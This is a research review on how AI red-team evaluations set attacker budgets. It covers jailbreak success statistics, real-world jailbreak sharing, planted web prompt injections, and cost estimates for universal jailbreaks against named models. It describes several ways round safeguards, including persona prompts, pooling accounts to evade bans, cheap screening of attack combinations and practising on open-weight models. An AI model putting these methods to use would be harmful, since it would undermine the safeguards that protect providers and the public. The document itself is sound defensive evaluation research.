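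The main objection to small problems, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that they can miss what real attackers do. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models of the time, which automated attacks had missed. So a slur test can show whether a search algorithm works, but a model that passes may still be easy to jailbreak in other ways.

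Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they are studying real security or trying to advance scientific understanding. Security research needs an attack budget that matches a real attacker's limits, while scientific research can use an artificial budget, as image researchers did with ε. But researchers still have to search thoroughly for attacks within that artificial budget.

### Defences that only raise the cost

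Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computation and say they aren't measuring how hard each defence is to break. They compare defences with cryptography, where breaking a good system would take more computation than current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't offer that kind of security.

Ehghaghi and colleagues, who argue for measuring a work factor, draw a different lesson from the same results. If a defence only has to make attacks take more effort than they are worth to likely attackers, breaking it with unlimited effort doesn't show that it is useless. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they call detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

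On Gemini-2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, and 29% of scenarios withstood the whole search. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence, so PIGuard would suit only a company that valued this protection highly.

The dispute is easier to settle if researchers separate the attacker's limit from the effort spent on testing. "No attack with a budget below C will work" is a claim about the attacker's limit, so an attack that needs 10,000 queries doesn't refute a claim about 100 queries. But a prompt that works on the first try does refute it, even if researchers spent months finding it, because anyone can copy the prompt and use it with a single query. To test a defence meant to increase the resources an attack needs, researchers should limit the resources the finished attack can use and put as much effort as they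 can into finding it. The retest of TAR did this by keeping the original threat model and searching harder within it.

The cheapest attack that researchers have found gives only an upper limit on what an attacker must pay, since someone may find a cheaper one. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the cost of three existing attacks, none of them adapted to a particular defence, so their figures don't establish a minimum. Nasr and colleagues searched much harder but report costs only in part. They give query counts for the evolutionary search, but no totals for computation or for the time people spent. (The testers behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) do ask human attackers to report how long each attempt took to develop.)

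Researchers should therefore put no limit on effort when they look for attacks, and judge deterrence by the resources needed to carry out the attacks they find. A designer who reports a near-zero ASR without stating a limit on the attacker can't argue, after someone breaks the defence, that it still deters attackers.

### How much does a run of failures prove?

If each of n independent tests has probability p of producing a harmful answer, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. With 95% confidence, 299 failures without a success rule out a rate of 1%, and 520 failures, one for each request in the widely used AdvBench collection, rule out rates above about 0.6%.

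Kaur asks how much such a result should lower the odds that the rate is p rather than half of p. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 failures divide those odds by ten, so AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough. For 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 failures only multiply the odds by 0.77. If the higher rate is one in 100,000, halving the odds takes about 139,000 failures. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can give good evidence about common harms but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

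A better attack can replace many prompts. One failure of the hypothetical test that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failed prompts with success rates of 0.1% against unsafe models and 0.05% against safe ones. But repeating the test adds evidence only if the repeats are independent. A search that can't find a certain kind of jailbreak will miss it every time, so further failures add little evidence.

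The AdvBench calculation also treats prompts as random draws, whereas an attacker chooses them. The fixed attack on undefended GPT-5 Mini failed in all 80 scenarios, so the same formula puts its success rate below 3.7%, yet the evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of those scenarios. The 3.7% bound is correct for the fixed template but doesn't apply to other attacks. The forecasting method of Feng and colleagues can't provide a bound for them either, because it requires some successes to estimate how vulnerability varies between requests.

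Published zeros can be hard to interpret even as counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that developers count different things, such as repeated runs of one task or tasks with up to 30 attempts each, so readers can't put the numbers into a formula for independent trials. A 0% reported without a total may not mean that every attack failed. For example, Nasr and colleagues write that people beat every challenge in their competition, but their tables give a 0.0% success rate for submissions against GPT-5 behind the Protect AI detector. This may be due to rounding or to the tables' stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's own task.

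### When to stop searching

A tester who can stop at any time can choose to stop when the results look good. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several attempt budgets before the test, reporting the results at each, and stating what happens when an attack succeeds early. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, so that others can see why the tester stopped.

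*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows a method from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each harmful request, it records how many attack strategies the tester tried before the first success. If no strategy worked, it counts the request as unbroken up to the limit, not as safe. A curve shows the share of requests broken after each strategy, and a summary score distinguishes models that break early from those that break late, even with the same final attack success rate.

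Another common rule is to stop when further effort adds little. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1, and that the gains had fallen sharply by the third step. It is reasonable to stop running TAP at that point, but the most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, which rewords a request persuasively and has no refinement steps. A tester who had only extended the TAP runs would have missed it.

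## What do real attackers spend?

Researchers can learn which attacks exist by searching without limits, but to justify a limit on the attacker they also need evidence of what real attackers do. This evidence comes from jailbreaks posted online, logs of real chats, companies' misuse reports, and web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI systems. None of these sources records how many attempts people make before a jailbreak works, which is the figure researchers most need to justify their budgets.

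### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A month after ChatGPT's release, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that people who attack machine learning systems use simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore given little priority to the attacks in research papers. People from industry had said "Real attackers guess" at a seminar that prompted the paper.

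The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues concerned classifiers, such as phishing detectors and spam filters. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data, and the few that the researchers examined more closely used decades-old tricks.

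This sample contains pages that the detector was undecided about and passed on for manual review, so it would miss a well-optimised attack, which would make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless. Incident reports also seldom record how an attacker found an input. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners may have needed fewer queries because they spent more time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and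 colleagues want threat models to include both dollar costs and human effort. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

Palit and Woods (2025) apply this reasoning to language models in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. They tested security filters only against attacks that change words or sentences, and left out GCG-style suffixes on the grounds that these take too much expertise and too many resources. That is reasonable for attackers who must make their own suffix, but anyone can paste in one that someone else has made.

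Gradients may also matter less than the slogan implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search as GCG but pick the changes at random. The random-search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues does this for language models. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, it succeeded far more often than GCG, though a long template helped it.

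### Jailbreaks in public

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them, and three people checked a sample of 400.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models came out. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary shared prompts and about 28 times the length of GCG's suffix, so these people apparently saw no reason to keep their prompts short.

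Shen and colleagues could count only the prompts people chose to post. Nine prompts in 100 days might have taken nine attempts or several thousand. Their data also leave out anyone who kept a working jailbreak private, as some people did. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to spread its prompts, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Chat logs include people who never post anything publicly. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, two of them from events at the hacker conference DEF CON. It counts a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if software rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success if the model's replies were toxic too. By this definition, there were about 110,000 attempts, and a third succeeded.

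Creo and colleagues compared roughly 104,000 conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, and all three were between successful jailbreaks and normal chats. They conclude that human-made jailbreaks have a practical ceiling on their complexity, and that attackers and defenders are not in an endless arms race.

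The definition weakens this conclusion. It would class a polite request for help with a weapon as normal conversation and a user who swore at the model as an attacker. Complexity is also a poor measure of effort, since an attacker may have failed a hundred times before finding a short, plain prompt that worked.

### What Google reports about state-linked groups

Companies that run chatbots can see attempts as well as results, at least for the accounts they catch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-sponsored hackers who used persona prompts, which give the model a role and a cover story. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert, then asked for help finding flaws in router software. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes a similar trick, reported by Google in November 2025, in which attackers posed as students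 in a hacking contest.

These are among the simplest jailbreaks known, although some of the groups behind them have the resources of a government. Simple methods may have been enough, or the hackers may have had little need for jailbreaks, since Google's analysts say that attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. Helping with a harmless-looking part of an operation doesn't count as a failure on any of the tests in this literature.

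Reports of real attacks give few numbers. The state-sponsored group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws and check that exploits worked. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (February 2026) covered a commercial campaign that collected Gemini's answers, apparently to train a cheaper copy. Its 100,000 prompts are ten times the number that Best-of-N allows for one request. Neither attacker was searching for a jailbreak, and a provider may find thousands of ordinary-looking prompts harder to spot than thousands of scrambled harmful requests. But both cases show that some attackers can send thousands of prompts before anyone stops them.

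Google's view is also incomplete, because its analysts can't count the attackers they miss and see little of what happens on other companies' models or on private computers. Ars Technica adds that the company is assessing threats to its own products and casts itself as both victim and hero. Attackers' methods are also changing quickly. In May, Google's analysts wrote that attackers had not yet found a breakthrough way past the core safeguards of frontier models. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used teams of autonomous agents instead of basic prompting. An agent can keep rewriting and resending prompts after a person would give up, so budgets based on human patience may soon be out of date.

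### One skilled attacker can supply the rest

Even if most attackers are unskilled, a defence against unskilled attacks may not be enough, because a few experts can publish methods that everyone else then copies. Creo and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call the present balance fragile.

There is good evidence that attackers copy existing jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues sorted their jailbreaks into 131 families of similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, lasting 42 days on average and coming from about two accounts each. The large families lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources and 24 accounts. Five of the tested prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Voting helps newcomers find the prompts that work. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses the votes on one jailbreak website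 to date when each prompt went "viral", and simulates novices who choose prompts by votes, though that choice is a modelling assumption. According to Computer Weekly, Google's January 2025 report described even a state-linked hacking group pasting publicly available jailbreaks into Gemini.

Companies can block a published prompt, but people can often get it working again with little effort. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 47.7% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 85.7%.

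Old templates can also work on newer models. He et al. retested CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates from 2024 that disguise a request as a programming task. With at most eight calls per request, it succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. DeepInception, another set of eight, succeeded on 24.1%. An attacker who copies the right template therefore doesn't need skill or many attempts.

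Copying can also be automatic. Google's analysts describe PROMPTSPY, Android malware that carries a ready-made prompt with a harmless persona. The malware sends Gemini the prompt and a description of the phone's screen, then taps where Gemini's answer indicates. Someone wrote the persona once, and every infected phone can use it.

There is weaker evidence that real attackers use suffixes optimised with gradients. These suffixes are mostly gibberish, so if many people had pasted them into chatbots, the jailbreaks that Creo and colleagues studied should have been less predictable than normal chats. They were not noticeably so. As far as anyone has documented, the attacks that spread are ones people can read and adapt. That could change as soon as someone publishes a suffix that works reliably on a popular model, so the average attacker's skill is a poor guide to the attacks a model will face.

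### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers can search for prompt injections directly. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news stories. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

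Reuse was the norm here too, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. Nearly all simply told the model to drop its task and do something else. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Like the attacker in image research, the people who wrote these wanted to hide something from human readers, but they hid whole sentences and had no need for small changes.

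Few of the injections resemble the attacks in AgentDojo, where an outsider tries to turn an agent against its user. Website operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, often to confuse or detect programs that collect their content. More than half were meant to make a model produce garbage. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested such injections in 5,200 trials, asking 13 models to summarise a page. The success rate was highest, at up to 8%, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

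Most injections on the web differ greatly from the attacks in the retests by Nasr and colleagues, which used a search that learned from each response. They are stock sentences that their writers may never have tested, closer to AgentDojo's fixed template, which never worked on GPT-5 Mini. But a search for known phrases can't find attacks in unfamiliar words, and a web crawl contains no private emails or shared documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would be more likely to plant one. An attacker could also practise on their own copy of an agent and leave only the finished text behind. The low rates therefore describe common injections on public pages and don't show what a targeted attacker would achieve.

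### What limits attempts on a commercial service

He and colleagues give the usual reasons for limiting target calls. Providers impose quotas and rate limits, and repeated adversarial prompts may lead to warnings, restricted access or suspension. Attackers can get around most of these measures.

A rate limit slows an attacker down. If a service allowed each account 100 messages a day, PAIR's 90 calls would fit into one day, while Best-of-N's 10,000 samples would take 100 days. An attacker with 100 accounts could send all 10,000 in one day.

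Price matters little to an attacker who wants only one harmful answer. An attempt with a 100-token prompt and a 250-token answer uses 350 tokens, so at an assumed $10 per million tokens, 90 attempts would cost about 32 cents and 10,000 would cost $35. Price becomes a constraint only for someone who wants thousands of harmful answers and needs thousands of attempts for each.

Suspension can stop an attacker completely, but only if the provider notices soon enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the provider bans the account with probability b. The chance of a success before the ban is

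p / (p + (1 − p) · b).

If p and b are both 1%, one account has about a 50% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five accounts succeeds is 97%. If the provider is ten times as vigilant, so that b is 10%, the chance is 9% with one account, 38% with five and 99% with 50. These figures assume that the provider can't tell that the accounts belong to the same person. If it can, it may ban them all at once.

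Attackers try to pool accounts and prevent them from being linked. Google's May report describes a group with links to China that used relay software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share their cost. Another group tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts, bypasses the checks for automated sign-ups, and then cancels the accounts. Others use browsers that disguise their device. A per-account limit is therefore a weak reason to assume a per-attacker limit, at least for organised groups.

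Providers can also make each attempt less informative to an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's layered spam detection. The early layers block attacks that need many queries, and the final decision combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. PAIR and TAP would work poorly without quick feedback, but a chatbot has to answer its users within seconds.

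Attackers can avoid all these limits by practicing on an open-weight model. They can make any number of attempts in private and send the service only the prompts that worked. As Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally, and anyone who runs one can switch off filters that came with it. Attackers usually still need some attempts on the real service, because prompts don't always transfer to another model and the practice copy may lack the company's filters, but they may not need many. An attack that He and colleagues built from known techniques succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls.

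### Which budgets fit which attackers

The table sets five kinds of attacker beside the published budgets that fit them best.

| Attacker | What plausibly limits them | Closest published budget | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Patience, and which jailbreaks they can find | Fixed templates, or about ten target calls | Evidence of copying; the number of calls is an assumption |
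| Persistent individual | Free time, one account's rate limit, the risk of a ban | 90 to 100 target calls | Evidence of months of activity; the number of calls is an assumption |
| Skilled group | How many accounts it can pool, and its members' time | 800 to 10,000 target calls | Evidence of pooling, but from state-linked groups; the number of calls is an assumption |
| Holder of open weights | Hardware and training data | Unlimited calls and changes to embeddings; thousands of fine-tuning steps | The lack of outside limits follows from holding the weights; what people spend is an assumption |
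| State | Secrecy and other priorities more than money | None of the usual limits | Evidence of thousands of prompts; the rest is an assumption |

Every number in the third column comes from a research paper, and no study of real attackers confirms any of them. The figure for persistent individuals is probably too low. The 28 most persistent accounts in Shen and colleagues' data were active for more than 100 days, and someone who tried five prompts a day for that long would make over 500 attempts. A limit of 100 calls would suit such users only if they divided their attempts among several requests.

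The entry for states is based on what they could do, but the reports mostly show them using personas and copied prompts. A tester would choose a small budget to match their observed behaviour and a very large one to match their resources. The larger budget is safer when a single success could do great harm, because a state that has managed with simple methods so far can spend more once those methods stop working.

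The rows also overlap, because a casual user can download one of the thousands of open-weight models that others have already fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and then needs no jailbreak. For harms that such a model can help with, a budget of ten calls to a commercial chatbot describes what the casual user does on that chatbot, but it doesn't measure the effort needed to get the same help elsewhere.

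## How do AI companies and outside testers set their budgets?

A company preparing to release a model has to choose a budget without knowing what real attackers will spend. Companies report their tests in system cards, documents published with a new model, and often give the budget as a number of attempts. Some outside testers count hours of expert work instead, and one group estimates a price in dollars.

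### Attempts in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses several budgets for the same model. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, the attacker probes Astra and changes strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts, n, and counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts. This success rate is the complement of ASR@B. The test excludes the classifiers that screen conversations in the released product, so even with a large budget it covers only one layer of protection.

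OpenAI reports that in its own automated tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over single queries. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plots the results for one and ten attempts, but doesn't explain why the test stops at 15. The 1,810 attacks in this test came from competitions in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition of this kind in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

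The same percentage can mean very different things if the budgets differ. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. The remaining 8.5% matches Gray Swan's figure for prompt injections, but Gray Swan's figure already allows for 15 attempts. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance on each independent attempt, at least one of 15 would succeed 74% of the time.

Anthropic has published prompt injection results for up to 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks them down by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, an attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts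 failed.

The two figures without safeguards also show why a company should publish success rates for more than one attempt count. Readers couldn't tell from the 200-attempt rate alone how quickly most of the successes came. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts and almost 100% after 200. The actual rate rose much more slowly, presumably because some scenarios were far harder than others.

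Summaries can leave out whether a success rate is per attempt or per scenario. For example, Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injections against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model is very robust. If it is the chance of success per attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds.

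Readers also need to know which safeguards were active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards for vetted users in fields such as biology. The same 200 attempts could give very different results on the two versions, and Anthropic states which one it used in each test. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This finding is more reassuring if the testers were skilled and searched for a long time, but the number of attempts doesn't measure their skill or the time they spent.

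### Hours of expert work

A human tester may think for an hour before sending a prompt, so tests with people often measure effort in time. The usual goal is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests instead of one. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

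That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and the comparison is useful because the same organisation did both searches. The seven hours for the second model is how long it took the institute's specialists, who know which methods have worked before and can build tools to try many variations. A newcomer might need weeks, while someone who already has a jailbreak for a similar model might need minutes. The figure also excludes the time the specialists spent learning their skills.

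Anthropic has used much larger budgets to test its constitutional classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs according to written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first test, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They could win up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

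Anthropic then put a more usable version online for a week in February 2025. About 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on a later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

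Such totals don't show how long a single attacker would need. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply, with 95% confidence, an average of at least 1,000 hours per jailbreak. But the 183 people who shared those 3,000 hours spent about 16 hours each, and many of them probably tried the same obvious ideas first. One person working for 1,000 hours would have time to learn how the classifiers behave, and could make progress that a series of newcomers would not.

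The 3,700 hours in the public test are misleading in the opposite direction because they combine the time of all participants, who averaged 11 hours each. The person who found the universal jailbreak may have needed only a small part of that total. To estimate an attacker's effort, testers would have to report how long each successful participant worked, how experienced they were and what they started with. Reporting how long unsuccessful participants persisted would also help, because an average over only the successful ones leaves out everyone who gave up.

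Prizes affect effort too. If one person had won the full $15,000 in the first test, the prize would have been at most $5 per hour of the participants' combined time. An attacker who wants the forbidden information may be willing to work much longer than someone hoping for a share of the prize.

### A price for a reusable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested models from four companies in June and July 2026. Their attacks combine 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

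A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any of five domains. Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72.

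| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the random combinations, Timm and colleagues give an average cost of $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one, however, so they also estimate the cost of finding and confirming the first. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

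cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, calculated from the number of tokens and the company's prices. The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts spent on each combination. The attacker first screens a combination on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. A share s of the combinations pass, and the attacker tests these on 103 requests in total to confirm that they are universal.

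V is the number of combinations available, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both the screen and the confirmation. V/W is therefore roughly the number of combinations the attacker has to try. R, which is at least 1, increases the required budget if the successful combinations are variations on the same idea.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, W is 20 and R is 1. The attacker tries 50 combinations on average and makes about 12.8 attempts on each (8 + 0.05 × 95), so the search costs about $64. Without the screen, running all 103 attempts on each of those 50 combinations would cost about $515.

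Timm and colleagues call the attacker who screens first "smart" and the one who doesn't "blind". The table shows their estimates for the two models with universal jailbreaks.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, smart | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, smart | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
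| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening makes the search about five to 11 times cheaper, which makes the safeguards look weaker. Timm and colleagues label costs below $500 "weak", costs from $500 to $5,000 "moderate" and higher costs "strong", but they don't justify these boundaries. By these labels, Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate against the smart attacker and strong against the blind one. The smart attacker is the more sensible assumption, because screening takes no special skill.

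The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. Timm and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, including the size of the screen and the definition of "universal", and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The formula covers only the attempts themselves and leaves out the attacker's time, banned accounts, and the work of building the software that combines techniques and judges answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates assume an attacker with their tools, and that for anyone else the figures are useful only for comparing models.

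In their own results, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker with the expert's list would need to try about two combinations on either model, while one choosing at random would need about 16 on Grok and 56 on Gemini. The dollar estimates are for random search, so they leave out both the savings from expertise and the cost of acquiring it.

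The confirmation stage works the other way and probably makes the estimates too high for many attackers. The researchers need 103 requests to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Someone who wants answers to five questions can simply ask them. (The formula passes a combination after 78 successes out of 103, although limiting false acceptances to 5%, as the researchers intended, would take about 85.)

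R is also hard to interpret as a cost. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one trick leave a model less exposed than ten unrelated tricks. That is plausible if attackers come up with their own ideas. But if an attacker picks at random from the researchers' pool, only the share of combinations that work matters, no matter how similar those combinations are.

Token prices also affect the estimated cost of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than for the previous version. At those prices, an attempt with a 2,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token answer costs about 22 cents. If a company halved its prices, the estimated cost would also halve, even though the safeguards would be just as strong.

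Timm and colleagues report a cost of more than $14,200 where they found no universal jailbreak. They use the same reasoning that limits an attack's success rate after a run of failures. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 333 in the whole pool does. The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, though Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, about 39% of attackers would find one for less than half that.

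The $14,200 limit is also puzzling because it is the same for both attackers and all four models, even though the models' prices differ. When almost no combination passes the screen, the smart attacker makes about eight attempts on each and the blind attacker makes 103, so by the formula the smart attacker's limit should be about 13 times lower. The $14,200 seems to be a common cap rather than a cost measured for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

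Errors by the automated judge may explain part of the result for biology. The judge counted an answer as a success only if three evaluators agreed. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average, below the required 75%. Ten of the expert's combinations still passed on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues found no sign that these errors affect comparisons between models, but comparisons between domains are less reliable.

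### A minimum standard

Timm and colleagues use these attacks to define a minimum standard for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help from a model. They argue that companies can meet it with publicly described defences that several already use, such as separate filters for inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations.

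Unlike most of the budgets above, this one is based on what defenders can reasonably be expected to stop. The researchers claim only that a company has little excuse for being vulnerable to these 1,500 combinations, not that real attackers would give up after trying them. It is therefore reasonable to fail a model that doesn't meet the standard, but a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is secure, and Timm and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't establish this.

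The main omission is attacks that learn from the target's responses. Timm and colleagues exclude them because running them on so many requests would cost too much, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. One excluded method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, introduced by Davies and colleagues in 2026, automatically found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The zero for Claude Fable 5 shows that the model resists a large set of fixed attacks, but an attacker with $14,200 would probably choose a different method.

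### From effort to risk

A company can't tell whether a model is safe to release from an estimate of hours or dollars alone, even an accurate one. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use such an estimate to judge safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm.

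The company first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards, and records how much effort this takes. It then enters the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, along with estimates of how many people attempt such harm, how much effort they are willing to put in, how likely they are to succeed with and without the assistant, and how much damage a success would do. The model estimates the extra harm the assistant would cause, which the company can compare with a limit it set in advance.

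A simplified example shows how the red team's effort figure enters the risk estimate. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse an assistant, and the share willing to spend more than h hours on a jailbreak is e^(−h/20), so they would persist for 20 hours on average. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break would stop about 30% of them. One that takes 100 hours would stop more than 99%, leaving about seven people. But if they persisted for 100 hours on average, the 100-hour safeguard would leave about 370 people, and the estimated risk would be more than 50 times higher even though the red team's measurement had not changed.

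A company can measure its red team's effort, but it has little evidence about how long real attackers keep trying. It also has to assume that the red team is about as skilled as the attackers. The company will overestimate the risk if its red team is more skilled, which is the safer mistake, and underestimate it if the attackers have better tools or more time to learn.

The example also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone, although many copy published ones. A safeguard that takes 100 hours to break offers little protection if a published jailbreak keeps working for months. Clymer and colleagues therefore want companies to keep updating the estimate after release and to respond quickly when the risk rises, so the argument also depends on the company's response time.

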